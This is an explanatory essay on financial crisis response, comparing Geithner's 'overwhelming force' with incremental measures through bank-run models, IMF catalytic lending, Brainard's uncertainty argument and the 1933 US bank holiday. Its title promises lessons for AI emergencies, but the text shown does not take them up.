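# Overwhelming Force or Step-by-Step Measures: Financial Crisis Response and Its Lessons for AI Emergencies

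## What a financial panic is and what "overwhelming force" means

A financial panic is a run on many institutions at once. Lenders to banks, funds and securities firms ask for their money back because they expect other lenders to ask too, and the rush can bring down firms that would otherwise have survived. Governments and central banks have fought panics for two centuries without agreeing on a method. Some officials respond incrementally, taking a limited measure for each failing firm or frozen market and doing more only when that falls short. Others argue that a panic ends only when the state commits so much money, so credibly, that lenders no longer have a reason to run. Timothy Geithner, who led the Federal Reserve Bank of New York when the crisis of 2007–2009 broke out and then served as US Treasury secretary until 2013, is the best-known advocate of that view. He calls the method "overwhelming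 force".

### How a run destroys a bank

Banks use deposits, which customers can withdraw on any day, to make mortgages and business loans that are repaid over years. Economists call this maturity transformation. *Are We Safe Yet?* (Geithner 2016) describes it as a valuable service that also leaves banks vulnerable to runs. Investment banks do something similar with very short-term borrowing, but their lenders aren't covered by deposit insurance.

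Suppose a bank holds $10 in cash and $90 in sound loans, and owes its depositors $92. The remaining $8 belongs to its owners and absorbs losses. Depositors then ask for $30, so the bank hands over its cash and must sell loans to raise the other $20. If buyers pay 80 cents on the dollar, the bank sells $25 of loans and survives, with $65 of loans left against $62 of deposits. If they pay only 70 cents, it must sell about $28.60 of loans. The loss of about $8.60 exceeds the owners' $8, and the bank is insolvent even though no borrower has missed a payment.

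The bank began that morning illiquid, unable to raise cash in time. The sale at 70 cents made it insolvent, meaning it owed more than its assets were worth. Depositors can work this out, and those who come early get paid in full while those who come late share what is left. Geithner (2014), in *The Bombs*, the introduction to his memoir *Stress Test*, therefore calls it rational for each person to join a stampede that is irrational for society as a whole.

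Damage spreads from one bank to others through prices. Gorton, an economist who studies banking panics, notes in *Stress for Success* (2015), his review of the memoir, that firms in need of cash sell their best assets because those raise the most. In 2007 and 2008, such sales pushed down the prices of top-rated securities backed by credit-card, car and student loans, though the trouble had started in mortgages. Falling prices led lenders to demand more collateral for the same loans, and borrowers had to sell more assets to provide it. Gorton argues that when every bank is selling, only the government is large enough to buy the banking system's assets.

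Fire sales also make it harder to tell an illiquid bank from an insolvent one, and much of the argument over rescues depends on that distinction. If the bank that survived at 80 cents values its remaining $65 of loans at the last sale price, they are counted as worth $52, and the bank looks $10 short even though it can eventually pay everyone. Geithner's memoir, as Gorton quotes it, describes a harder case, in which a security that sold for $100 a month ago has no buyer at $30 today and might be worth $89 in five years. Nobody can tell at the time which price is right. Ten years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, analysts still disagreed about whether it had been solvent.

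### Bagehot's rule and its gaps

The classic advice for officials in this position comes from Walter Bagehot, the English journalist who edited *The Economist* and published *Lombard Street* in 1873. Later central bankers summarized it as lending freely in a panic, on good security, at a high rate. A central bank that does this is called a lender of last resort. A bank like the one above then doesn't have to sell anything, because it can pledge its loans for cash and keep its cushion. The security protects the central bank against loss, and the high rate gives borrowers a reason to return to ordinary lenders once those lenders come back.

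Gorton calls the rule "passive and incomplete". It is passive because the central bank opens its lending window and then waits for banks to come, and many will not. A bank that borrows from the window risks looking weak, and if the news gets out, its other lenders may run. Economists call this stigma. Gorton cites an estimate by Armantier and colleagues that American banks would pay on average at least 44 basis points (0.44 of a percentage point) more to borrow elsewhere, and 143 basis points more after Lehman's bankruptcy. In Britain, Parliament attributed the run on the bank Northern Rock to a BBC leak that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency loans. In Gorton's account, Bagehot never had to face the problem because discount houses stood between the country banks and the Bank of England and kept the names of distressed borrowers secret.

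The charge that Bagehot's rule is incomplete has more to do with what a loan can achieve. Geithner (2019), in *The Early Phases of the Financial Crisis*, an essay on the lender of last resort, complains that Bagehot gives no guidance on how widely a central bank should lend or how much risk it should take. He adds that the rule suits a system made up mostly of banks, which the American system no longer was. A secured loan also does little for a firm that has lost its capital cushion. The central bank lends somewhat less than the collateral is worth to protect itself, so the firm's other creditors know that nobody has promised to repay them in full, and they take the central bank's cash and leave. Geithner argues that stopping them requires guarantees of the firm's debts and new capital, which a central bank may have no legal power to provide.

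This criticism of the formula is fair, but it is slightly unfair to Bagehot, who had already expressed most of the modern idea. Geithner himself quotes *Lombard Street*'s warning that the worst policy is "to lend a great deal, and yet not give the public confidence" that the lending will be enough. Gorton recalls Bagehot's quotation from a Bank of England director about the panic of 1825, when the Bank lent by means it had never used before.

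### What "overwhelming force" adds

Gorton reads "overwhelming force", the central term of Geithner's memoir, as a credibly large amount of committed resources that officials can use at their discretion during a crisis. The definition doesn't require them to spend the money. In old bank runs, a bank would stack cash in its front window so that the queue outside could see it and go home, and Geithner calls the approach putting "money in the window". His standard example is American deposit insurance, in force since 1934, which leaves insured depositors with nothing to gain by rushing to withdraw their money.

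Geithner recalls that in the Thai crisis of 1997, the aim was a sum of money that looked large relative to the liabilities that creditors could demand in a run. Those liabilities are much larger than the losses anyone expects. In the invented bank above, the loans are sound and the true loss may be zero, but depositors could demand $92. Gorton acknowledges that no one can calculate a sufficient sum in advance. He also points out that once a government promises to stand behind the banks, the question becomes whether the government itself can pay. Investors have asked this about other countries, though rarely about the United States.

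Discretion matters in the definition because runs develop faster than legislatures can act. Geithner's 2016 essay compares requiring legislative approval for each rescue to making a fire brigade apply to the town council for hoses after the fire has started. The tools vary. Gorton counts blanket guarantees, asset purchases, nationalisations, deposit freezes and bank holidays among policies of this type, and says their success depended on whether people believed in the resources behind them.

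Gorton traces the doctrine to Geithner's years as a Treasury official in the 1990s. A currency crisis hit Mexico at the end of 1994, after what *Tequila Hangover*, a chapter in the official history of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes as stubborn adherence to a strong currency. Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea followed in 1997. In these crises, whole countries were in the position of the bank in the example, and the IMF and foreign governments lent them dollars. Stephen Grenville of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that the experience taught Geithner much. He writes in his review of Geithner's memoir that each crisis was "faced anew", with no lessons drawn out for 2008. Geithner does write in his introduction that many lessons of those years guided him later, but that is a participant's recollection, written after the method had worked for him, and the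 early record was mixed. By his own account, what he and his colleagues took for overwhelming force did not stop the run in Korea, because investors doubted the commitment.

The phrase comes from the military. Colin Powell, the American general who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff during the 1991 Gulf War, concluded from the Vietnam War that a country should either stay out of a fight or enter it with overwhelming force, and this became part of the Powell doctrine. Geithner accordingly calls piecemeal crisis-fighting the "Vietnam approach". But an army usually has to fight to win, whereas a financial commitment works best when nobody draws on it. The idea is also older in finance than the phrase. Gorton cites Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, who kept the New York Stock Exchange shut for more than four months in response to the crisis of August 1914, and concludes that Geithner rediscovered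 the idea.

### Gradual first, then fast

Geithner recommends overwhelming force when a crisis is spreading quickly, not the largest possible measure at the first sign of trouble. When Brunswick Group, an advisory firm, asked whether he would rather act too soon or too late, he answered that there is no bright line. Gradual moves make sense in the early stage, he said, but once things are eroding rapidly and the run is spreading, officials must be able to escalate quickly and with overwhelming force. He gives the same rule in *Firefighting* (Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson, 2019), written with two colleagues from the crisis, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Henry Paulson, his predecessor at the Treasury. *Firefighting* warns against treating every setback at a big bank as the start of a catastrophe, but argues that underreacting is much more dangerous than overreacting when a crisis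 has become systemic.

One reason to wait before using overwhelming force is that some of the falling prices and failing firms are a correction that has to happen. Geithner argues in his 2019 essay that after a long boom in housing and debt, the Federal Reserve could not have prevented every decline and failure and should not have tried. Another reason, according to Gorton, is that using such force too early may signal that the situation is worse than the market thinks.

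There is little evidence that emergency measures frighten markets by signalling official alarm. On 11 March 2008 the Federal Reserve offered to lend Treasury securities to the big dealers in exchange for mortgage-agency securities that were becoming hard to trade. Geithner recalls a mixed reaction, because some in the market saw the offer as help for Bear Stearns, a weak investment bank, and as a sign that the Fed was alarmed. Bear Stearns needed an emergency loan three days later. Since the fear was justified, we cannot tell from this episode whether the announcement created it or only conveyed what officials already felt.

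The rule's advice to move gradually at first is also in tension with its call for pre-emption. The same 2019 essay urges officials to act before a run gathers momentum, since a backstop that arrives later will not work, and to err towards acting sooner when they have the full set of tools and see a substantial risk of panic. Officials can both start gradually and pre-empt a panic only if they can tell roughly when the first stage is about to end, and Geithner, borrowing from Hemingway, describes runs as happening gradually, then suddenly.

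### Moral hazard

The long-standing objection to financial rescues is moral hazard: people who expect someone else to bear their losses take more risk. The objection predates Bagehot. Henry Thornton, writing on the Bank of England in 1802, warned that relieving every distress of rash country banks might "encourage their improvidence". Applied to overwhelming force, the objection is that if a promise is large enough to calm every creditor, creditors will stop worrying about where their money goes, which sets up the next crisis. Geithner distinguishes this objection from the belief that the reckless deserve to be punished, which he calls the "Old Testament view".

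He accepts both as sound guides in a normal recession or a limited crisis, but not in a panic. If the government then lets a large firm fail or forces losses on its lenders, lenders to every similar firm fear the same treatment and pull their money from strong and weak firms alike. In his 2016 essay, he adds that a government that holds back to avoid moral hazard may end up guaranteeing far more than if it had acted at once. He would rather limit risk-taking beforehand through capital requirements, and keep investors unsure how fast and how far official support would grow. That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with his memoir, where he blames uncertainty about the government's intentions for prolonging the panic. The two are consistent only if officials stay vague before a panic and become explicit once it has begun.

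Gorton sides with Geithner and goes further. He blames short-term debt for panics, noting that runs plagued banking before there were central banks or bailouts, and that the United States had deposit insurance and large banks from 1934 to 2007 without a financial crisis. This is a good historical point, but it shows only that a panic can happen without moral hazard, and Gorton calls the research on how much moral hazard matters worse than mixed. He discloses that he consulted from 1996 to 2008 for a unit of AIG, one of the firms rescued in 2008.

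"Not now" is a convincing answer only in a real panic. Geithner wants weak firms to fail and their creditors to lose money in ordinary trouble, but wants neither in a systemic run, so mistaking either situation for the other does harm. He admits that officials may not know how vulnerable the system is until the run is under way. Hindsight makes the rule look better than it is because the rule can be fitted to any outcome. If a small step worked, the trouble was never systemic, and if it failed, the time for small steps had passed. A fair test has to identify when a small step was enough and how officials could have known that from what they could see at the time.

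## Why a large commitment can stop a run, and when a partial one is enough

The amount of support needed to stop a run depends on what each depositor expects the others to do. If all depositors know the same facts about their bank, economic theory implies that the support must cover almost everyone who could leave. If their information differs slightly, a smaller sum can be enough. Both results depend on conditions, some of which officials can check before they choose how much to commit.

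### One bank, two possible outcomes

Most later work on runs starts from the model in Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). In the model, people put money in a bank before they know when they will need it. Each person later learns privately whether he must spend at once or can wait. Nobody else can verify this, so the bank cannot sell insurance against needing cash early. Instead, it lets depositors withdraw a fixed sum on demand and pays them in the order they arrive until the money runs out.

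If only depositors who need cash withdraw, everyone does better than they would by investing alone. But the bank has promised more in total than it could raise by ending all its investments early, so anyone who expects a general rush to withdraw should join it. Calm and panic are both equilibria because in each case, every person's choice is the best response to everyone else's. Almost anything depositors all observe can move the bank from one to the other, including a bad earnings report, a run elsewhere or even sunspots. A bank could prevent runs by promising no more than it could raise at once, but Diamond and Dybvig show that it would then be no more useful to depositors than investing on their own.

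A hypothetical bank owes 100 depositors 1 each. Its loans have a face value of 100 and will pay 120 at maturity, but would fetch only 60 if the bank sold them now. Depositors who don't need cash prefer to wait, as long as they will get their money back in full.

Suppose n depositors leave. To pay out 1 today, the bank must sell loans that would have paid 2, so its remaining loans will pay 120 − 2n. It still owes 100 − n, and it can pay those who waited only if

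120 − 2n ≥ 100 − n, or n ≤ 20.

A depositor who expects 15 others to leave should therefore stay. If she expects 40 to leave, she should go too, because the 60 people who waited will share only 40 from the remaining loans. If everyone leaves, the bank raises only 60, so the last 40 people in the queue get nothing.

Now a central bank offers to lend up to B, free of interest and with first claim on the bank's assets. The bank borrows before it sells anything, so it sells loans only to cover withdrawals beyond B. At maturity it must repay the central bank as well as the remaining depositors, and the condition becomes

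120 − 2(n − B) ≥ B + 100 − n, or n ≤ 20 + B.

A backstop of 30 lets the bank survive 50 withdrawals, but a depositor who expects everyone else to withdraw should still withdraw. In a full run, the bank would pledge a quarter of its loans to borrow 30 and sell the rest for 45, leaving 25 depositors with nothing. With a backstop of 80, the bank can pay all 100 depositors. It would borrow 80, sell a third of its loans for 20, and repay the central bank with the 80 that the other loans bring in. Nobody then has a reason to withdraw merely because others might, and if depositors believe the promise, the central bank never lends anything.

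Diamond and Dybvig prove a similar result for deposit insurance. When the normal number of withdrawals is predictable, a government can back its guarantee with a tax that it never has to levy, even if the tax would be a clumsy one. A private insurer must hold reserves to be believed. Suspending withdrawals can also prevent a run. If the bank in the example announced that it would stop paying after 20 withdrawals, those who could wait would know their money was safe. But when the need for cash varies unpredictably, a suspension also shuts out people who need their money that day.

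Dybvig later told Olin Blog (2017), published by the business school at Washington University in St. Louis, that complete deposit insurance is better than partial insurance. According to a critical essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the number of countries with explicit deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after Diamond and Dybvig's paper appeared in 1983, and the paper almost certainly contributed to the increase.

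### When the loans are bad

The same essay, reprinted by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), stresses that the model's bank holds riskless investments, so its only problem is panic. Changing one number in the example shows why this matters so much for the size of a rescue.

Suppose the bank's loans will pay only 90. The central bank can lend enough to cover every withdrawal, but it takes its money back first, so the 100 − n depositors who wait must share 90 − n. If nobody leaves, they get 90 cents each. After 50 withdrawals they get 80 cents, and after 90 they get nothing. No amount of lending removes the reason to leave, and each new loan makes waiting worse. Geithner's point that a secured loan does little for a bank without capital may therefore be too mild. In *Guarantor of Last Resort*, the legal scholar Judge cites a warning by Calomiris and Khan that such a loan can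 even cause a run, because it puts the central bank ahead of depositors for repayment.

The bank needs 10 of new capital. Even then it has no margin, and ruling out a full run would take a backstop of 90 instead of 80. A government guarantee of all deposits both covers the missing 10 and promises the rest. Judge therefore argues that a guarantee stops a run whatever started it, provided people trust the government to pay.

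Diamond and Dybvig acknowledge that risky assets weaken the case for central bank lending. If the central bank must rescue every bank that runs short, banks have an incentive to take the same risks together. If it can refuse, depositors can run because they doubt it will help.

A self-fulfilling run is therefore possible only in a middle range, when a bank's finances are neither very bad nor very good. Saka, Fuertes and Kalotychou (2014) make this point about government debt in *ECB Policy and Eurozone Fragility*. Governments with very bad finances default and those with very good finances repay, whatever investors expect. Suppose the bank in the example can always sell its loans quickly for half of what they will eventually pay. It is then insolvent if the loans will pay less than 100, and it can survive any run if they will pay 200 or more. A backstop of B lowers the upper limit to 200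 − B. Partial support narrows the middle range even in this model, but the model cannot predict what happens to a bank still inside it.

### Why a smaller sum can be enough

Models called global games predict what depositors will do within that range. In these models, each depositor has a slightly different estimate of what the loans will pay, and none knows exactly what the others' estimates are. A depositor with a very low estimate withdraws whatever the others do. Someone with a slightly higher estimate knows that those depositors will withdraw, so she withdraws too, and the same reasoning extends to people with higher estimates still. Similar reasoning runs downward from depositors whose estimates are so high that they always stay. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, and depositors withdraw if their estimates are below it and stay if they are above it.

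If private estimates are accurate and public information is poor, a depositor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff cannot tell whether it is high or low compared with everyone else's. Any number of departures from 0 to 100 therefore seems equally likely to her. When the loans will pay 120, a bank with a backstop of B survives up to 20 + B departures, so she puts its chance of survival at 20 + B per cent. If she would gain as much by staying with a bank that survives as she would lose by staying with one that fails, she waits when that chance is better than half, which requires a backstop of more than 30.

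| Backstop | Departures the bank can survive if its loans pay 120 | Full run possible if everyone knows the loans will pay 120? | Loan value below which a run occurs if estimates differ slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Yes | 150 |
| 30 | 50 | Yes | 120 |
| 50 | 70 | Yes | 100 |
| 80 | 100 | No | 100 |

With a backstop of 50, runs hit only insolvent banks, even though 50 would not cover a full run. But the backstop needed depends on how much lenders fear a mistake. If the loss from staying with a failing bank is ten times the gain from staying with a sound one, the depositor at the cutoff needs a 91 per cent chance that the bank will survive, and the backstop must be about 71, most of the way back to 80.

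Corsetti, Guimaraes and Roubini (2003), in *International Lending of Last Resort and Moral Hazard*, use this approach to study IMF loans. The IMF usually cannot cover everything that foreign lenders might withdraw from a country, so it lends part of the sum in the hope that private lenders will stay, which is known as catalytic finance. In the paper's model, the IMF and private fund managers each have a noisy estimate of the country's prospects, and the IMF lends only if it expects repayment. Managers are willing to stay despite worse news when the IMF has a larger fund or is better informed. Better information helps because managers can be more confident that the IMF will step in when they think it should.

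Support can also improve the borrower's behaviour. Morris and Shin (2006), in *Catalytic finance*, find that rescues sometimes make governments more willing to undertake painful reforms. Corsetti and colleagues explain that a government that expects a crisis even if it reforms has little reason to accept the political damage, and a backstop gives the reform a chance of success. In one of their simulations, the government reforms only while the available support stays below about a sixth of the country's debt. In another, with a weaker economy, it does not reform without support, reforms when support is moderate, and stops once support exceeds about a third of the debt. They still expect moral hazard to be the main concern in designing such lending.

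In this theory, partial support fails when the country's prospects are so poor that the signals private lenders receive make them leave whether or not the IMF lends. Brandes and Schüle (2007), in *IMF's Assistance*, restate Morris and Shin's condition that, for partial support to work, the IMF's loan, the government's effort and the private lenders' patience must also be strategic complements, so that more of one encourages more of the others. If the government instead expects the IMF to pay regardless, it may skip the reforms, and lenders who foresee this will leave.

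Corsetti and colleagues assume that public information has almost no weight when they work out the effect of the IMF's lending. If everyone sees the same bank queue on television or reads the same downgrade, and trusts it more than private estimates, both calm and panic can become self-fulfilling again. They also assume that a country slightly short of cash can sell a few more assets, so a small gap does limited damage. In the older models that require full coverage, falling short by one cent does as much damage as falling short by a billion dollars. A debt contract that puts the borrower in default after one missed payment is closer to the older models.

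*Doing More With Less* (2020) acknowledges in its research summary that catalytic lending has a mixed record. In the Bank of England paper *How can the IMF catalyse private capital flows*, Penalver calls the programmes disappointing and finds that private inflows fell far short of projections. The IMF paper *Bedfellows, Hostages, or Perfect Strangers* (2002) concludes that the method is less reliable when capital is fleeing a country. Corsetti and colleagues count Mexico and Brazil as successes, South Korea as a partial success, and Russia, Argentina and Indonesia as failures. But their theory predicts failure in weak economies however well the method works elsewhere, so we cannot tell from this tally whether the failed loans were too small or the borrowers too weak. They also argue that almost no crisis has been one of pure illiquidity, which makes the case for unlimited lending look weaker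 than it does in Diamond and Dybvig's riskless model.

### Brainard's argument for caution

Officials rarely know how strongly a measure will work. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed that this uncertainty changes the best policy, and economists still use his result to argue for smaller steps.

Suppose officials want to produce an effect of size y, and each unit of policy has an average effect a with variance s². They choose a dose x and dislike errors in proportion to their square. Their expected loss is (y − ax)² + s²x². The first term is the cost of aiming below the target, and the second is the risk that the policy itself adds, which grows with the dose. The loss is smallest at

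x = ay/(a² + s²).

If a tool's effect per unit averages a = 1, with a standard deviation of s = 0.5, the best dose is 80 per cent of the one that would hit the target on average. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the argument over time and finds that gradual adjustment is generally best. Officials who expect a blunt tool to have unpredictable effects therefore have a good reason to use less of it.

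A run can break the assumptions behind this result. Suppose a unit of policy is equally likely to have an effect of 0.5 or 1.5, which gives the same average and variance as before. If the panic stops only when the total effect reaches y, a dose of two-thirds of y works half the time, and a dose of 2y always works. Any dose in between, including Brainard's 80 per cent of y, costs more than the smaller one and succeeds no more often. Officials should choose either the smaller dose or 2y, which is twice what would be enough if policy had its average effect, depending on how much damage failure would do.

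There is also more reason to use a larger dose when losses cause further losses. If officials use the 80 per cent dose and it turns out to be weak, 60 per cent of the problem remains. If that remainder doubles before they can act again, the problem will be larger than it was at the start. In an ordinary recession, by contrast, a central bank that has done too little can usually do more at its next meeting.

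Worst-case planning also raises the dose. Officials who don't trust their estimate of the odds may try to limit the largest possible error. At 80 per cent of the full dose, the effect could fall short by 0.6y, while at the full dose the error in either direction is at most 0.5y, so a worst-case planner uses the full dose even without a threshold. But if overshooting could do the greater harm, for instance by bankrupting the government that gives the guarantee, the same reasoning can favour a smaller dose.

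In Brainard's formula, every extra unit of policy adds risk, but a larger backstop can reduce risk. In the worked example, raising the backstop from 30 to 80 can lower the amount the central bank eventually lends.

### Waiting for information, and what early action reveals

Waiting has value when officials may learn something and cannot easily reverse their decision. Suppose they think it equally likely that the bank's loans will pay 120 or 90. A guarantee today prevents any run and costs the public 10 if the loans are bad, or 5 on average. A week's inspection would show how much the loans will pay. Officials could then guarantee a sound bank at no cost, or close an insolvent one and leave its creditors with the loss.

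A full run during that week would force the bank to sell all its loans for 60. That would destroy 60 of value if the loans are good and 30 if they are bad, or 45 on average. If officials weigh public money and lost value equally, they should wait as long as the chance of a run during the week is below 5/45, or one in nine. Geithner's advice to move gradually at first and then forcefully fits this calculation, because the chance of a run rises as a panic spreads. The calculation leaves out the alarm that closing one bank may cause at others, and including it would favour acting sooner.

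Early action also gives the market information. Corsetti and colleagues describe how private lenders gain by waiting to see what the IMF does, while the IMF gains by moving first because it can influence them. If the IMF's information is good enough, lenders may ignore their own estimates and follow the IMF.

Brandes and Schüle calculate how much difference this makes. They measure a country's liquid resources as a share of its debt, so that a country between 0 and 1 is solvent but vulnerable to a run. If the IMF is much less informed than private lenders, it affects the outcome only through the money it lends. When it holds a fifth of the debt and offers another tenth, its decision determines the outcome only for countries within a range 0.3 wide on this scale, and one loan may not be enough. If the IMF is much better informed than private lenders, its decision determines the outcome for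 every country between 0 and 1, and leaving its first loan in place can stop the run. The same influence makes a refusal dangerous, because private lenders will also abandon a country that could have survived.

In the models, an offer of help is good news because the IMF lends only when it expects to be repaid, and everyone already knows that the country is in trouble. Gorton's warning about using force too early applies when investors have not yet noticed a problem. A standing programme, open to many banks on terms fixed in advance, reveals less about any one bank than a rescue of that bank alone.

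### Choosing between a large measure and a small one

The case for a large commitment is strongest when support achieves little unless it reaches a threshold. Creditors create such a threshold when they can withdraw at face value the next day and all watch the same news. When creditors cannot withdraw quickly, or a borrower can cover a small gap at a small cost, officials have more reason to start with a partial measure.

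The kind of support that can work depends on whether the bank is solvent. An enormous loan cannot rescue the bank whose assets will pay 90, but a modest injection of capital and a credible promise can. The size of a promise matters only if people believe the government can keep it. Saka and colleagues cite Corsetti and Dedola's finding that a central bank needs its treasury's support to be a credible backstop. They add that this support is harder to secure in a monetary union without political unity, which was the problem behind the European Central Bank's pledge to save the euro.

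How quickly officials act can affect both how much help a bank needs and what kind. If forced sales push the price of the example bank's loans from 60 down to 40, the bank can survive losing only 10 depositors instead of 20, and the backstop needed to rule out a run rises from 80 to 90. If the price stays at 60 but officials wait until the bank has sold loans to pay 25 depositors, its remaining loans will bring in only 70, but it will still owe 75, so lending alone can no longer save it.

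These considerations conflict when a run is moving fast and nobody knows whether the bank is solvent. Waiting for information may allow a failure that nobody can undo. Whether a measure can be reversed then matters more than its size, and a large temporary promise can be easier to take back than a small permanent one. Judge proposes giving the US Treasury secretary standing power to guarantee short-term debts in a panic. All guarantees would expire within two years of the first use of the power, and officials would use that time to find out what was wrong and agree on a lasting remedy. The guarantee could still cost a great deal if the debts turned out to be bad, and lenders might expect the government to extend it, so her proposal also prohibits repeat protection.

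## The American bank holiday of 1933

Suspending withdrawals can in theory prevent a run, and American officials tried it in early 1933, first state by state and then nationwide. The state closures, known as bank holidays, spread the run, but the national holiday that President Franklin Roosevelt declared two days after taking office ended it.

### Closures that spread the run

Thousands of American banks had failed since 1930, and Nevada had closed all its banks in late 1932. Even so, currency in circulation, a rough measure of hoarding, held steady at about $5.4 billion in the six weeks to 8 February 1933. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, argues that the governor of Michigan set off the panic on 14 February by closing every bank in the state to prevent the failure of one, the Union Guardian Trust Company of Detroit.

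Francis Awalt, who supervised the national banks as acting Comptroller of the Currency, describes the negotiations in *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (1969). The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal agency that lent to banks, would help the trust company only if Henry Ford let the RFC be repaid ahead of the $7.5 million his company had on deposit there. Ford refused, and said that if the trust company didn't open the next morning, he would withdraw $25 million from the First National Bank of Detroit. Awalt then decided he couldn't let the city's two largest banks open, because Ford would get his money at the expense of other depositors.

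Awalt had opposed a closure in Michigan because he was sure it would spread. A depositor in Ohio now knew that a governor could freeze every account in a state, including those at sound banks, and that her own account might be next. Michigan also drew cash from neighbouring states. A newspaper report reproduced in *First National Bank (Manistique, MI)* describes Western Union telling its offices in nearby states to send currency by armoured truck.

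The governors of Ohio and Indiana publicly denied that they would follow Michigan in declaring a bank holiday. Maryland's governor said he saw no justification for the withdrawals in Baltimore, then closed the banks to stop them. By 4 March every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals. Indiana's governor could still claim he had declared no holiday, because a new law let banks there limit withdrawals to a tenth of one per cent of deposits.

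| Week ending | Currency in circulation ($ billion) | What happened that week |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | 5.47 | |
| 15 February | 5.56 | Michigan closes its banks |
| 22 February | 5.70 | |
| 1 March | 6.43 | Maryland closes its banks |
| 8 March | 7.25 | National closure begins |
| 15 March | 6.98 | Banks begin to reopen |
| 22 March | 6.32 | |
| 29 March | 6.07 | |

These figures, which Silber takes from Federal Reserve records, show an increase of only $140 million in the week after Michigan's closure, then more than $700 million in each of the next two weeks. According to the Cato Institute's summary of his account, the historian Robert Lynn Fuller argues that depositors became hysterical only after states began shutting banks or limiting withdrawals. The timing fits his argument but doesn't prove it, since governors were also closing banks because withdrawals were rising.

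### The national closure, step by step

By 3 March the run had reached the central bank. Anyone holding dollars could still demand gold for them, and many people expected Roosevelt to devalue. In *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?*, Wigmore (1987) finds that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lost 61 per cent of its gold reserves between 1 February and 4 March. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago refused its request for help.

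With one day left in office, President Herbert Hoover would not close the banks alone. His attorney general thought the only legal authority for doing so, a wartime law from 1917, was very weak. Hoover wanted Roosevelt to agree beforehand to call Congress into session, but Roosevelt would not commit before his inauguration. Treasury and Federal Reserve officials therefore spent the night trying to persuade governors to close the banks in their states. Awalt recalls that they sent a fire engine to wake the governor of Pennsylvania.

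Roosevelt issued his proclamation shortly after midnight on Monday 6 March, suspending all banking transactions for four days. Dighe explains in *Saving Private Capitalism* that when one state closed its banks, depositors in other states feared theirs would be next, and that a national closure avoided this problem because every bank was already shut.

The new administration had no agreed plan for reopening the banks. Much of the plan it adopted came from Hoover's Treasury secretary, Ogden Mills, who had proposed on 4 March that officials sort the banks into three classes. Banks that could meet all demands would open first, with as much currency as they needed. A second group would open later, once their finances had been repaired, and the rest would stay closed unless somebody could reorganise them. Awalt already had drafts of two main parts of the necessary legislation locked in his office.

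Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on 9 March, about nine hours after it was introduced. The Act confirmed the president's power over banking in an emergency. It allowed the Comptroller to put conservators in charge of damaged national banks, and allowed the Reconstruction Finance Corporation to buy preferred shares in banks that lacked capital. It also let the Federal Reserve issue new notes backed by ordinary bank assets instead of gold. Roosevelt extended the closure that night.

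Federal officials then had a few days to judge about 7,000 banks, while state authorities handled another 11,000. The banks' most recent examination reports were often out of date. In Philadelphia, according to Dighe, the head of the regional Federal Reserve Bank had 800 reports to review over one weekend, so he and the president of a large local bank listed the banks they both thought were sound.

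The hardest decision concerned the Bank of America, which had a million depositors in California. The head of the San Francisco Reserve Bank wanted to keep it shut, but a newer examination had not found it insolvent, and Awalt feared that keeping it closed would harm the whole country west of Chicago. The Reserve Bank gave way at about two in the morning, after hours of telephone calls.

Roosevelt read Awalt a draft of his radio address on 11 March. When Awalt began to say that some unsound banks might reopen in the hurry, the president interrupted and insisted that only sound banks would open. An estimated 60 million people heard the address the following evening. Roosevelt explained how the reopening would work, said that the new currency would let reopened banks meet every legitimate demand, and told listeners that their money would be safer in those banks "than under the mattress". Banks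 in the twelve Federal Reserve cities opened on Monday 13 March, those in about 250 other cities on Tuesday, and the rest from Wednesday.

### What happened when the banks reopened

Depositors queued to put money back. By the end of March they had returned $1.18 billion of the $1.78 billion they had withdrawn since early February. Dighe notes that more than half of the returned money was gold. On 8 March the Federal Reserve had threatened to publish the names of people who had withdrawn gold since 1 February and not brought it back, so restored confidence, the usual explanation, may not fully explain the returns.

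The timing suggests that confidence still mattered a great deal. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, report that people returned $370 million in gold coin and certificates between 4 and 15 March, and another $260 million in the second half of the month. Currency in circulation fell by about $910 million between 15 and 29 March. Most of what people returned after the reopening was therefore ordinary paper money, which the threat did not cover.

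The stock exchange reopened on 15 March, and the Dow Jones index closed 15.34 per cent above its level on 3 March. Silber tests whether this exceeded ordinary movement over such a long gap. Prices had recently varied by about 2.48 per cent a day, which implies a typical movement of 2.48 × √8, or about 7 per cent, over eight trading days. The rise, 14.27 per cent as a continuously compounded return, was about twice that and statistically significant. But the *Chicago Tribune* also credited Roosevelt's plan to cut federal spending, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the banks.

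By 15 March about half of the country's banks had reopened, and they held around 90 per cent of all bank assets. Jaremski and colleagues count more than 18,000 banks, of which 11,000 reopened within three weeks and another 3,000 in the following three months. Just under 4,000 banks closed permanently or needed substantial new capital before they could reopen. Most of the reopened banks survived. Wigmore counts only 154 bank closures in the rest of 1933, while Silber gives an average of 1,699 suspensions a year from 1930 to 1932.

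### The guarantee behind the reopening

The closure stopped withdrawals while Congress passed a law, the government printed notes and officials chose which banks to open, but it did not make any bank safer. Michigan's banks had been shut for almost three weeks when the national closure began, and depositors had no better reason to trust them than before. Mills had warned that declaring a holiday without being sure that legislation would follow might be fatal.

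Silber attributes the holiday's success to the promise that reopened banks could turn their assets into as much currency as depositors demanded. He calls this de facto 100 per cent deposit insurance. The promise went further than the formal federal insurance that began in January 1934, which initially covered only $2,500 per account. That limit left large depositors with a reason to run.

The law alone did not create this guarantee, because a regional Reserve Bank could refuse to lend against assets it considered too risky. The Reserve Banks worried about their own losses, so on 11 March Roosevelt promised, in a message the Treasury telegraphed to New York, to ask Congress to cover any losses on their emergency loans. The Treasury also insisted that each Reserve Bank approve the reopening of member banks in its district. According to Awalt, a Reserve Bank that approved a reopening would then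 have to support the bank "one hundred per cent".

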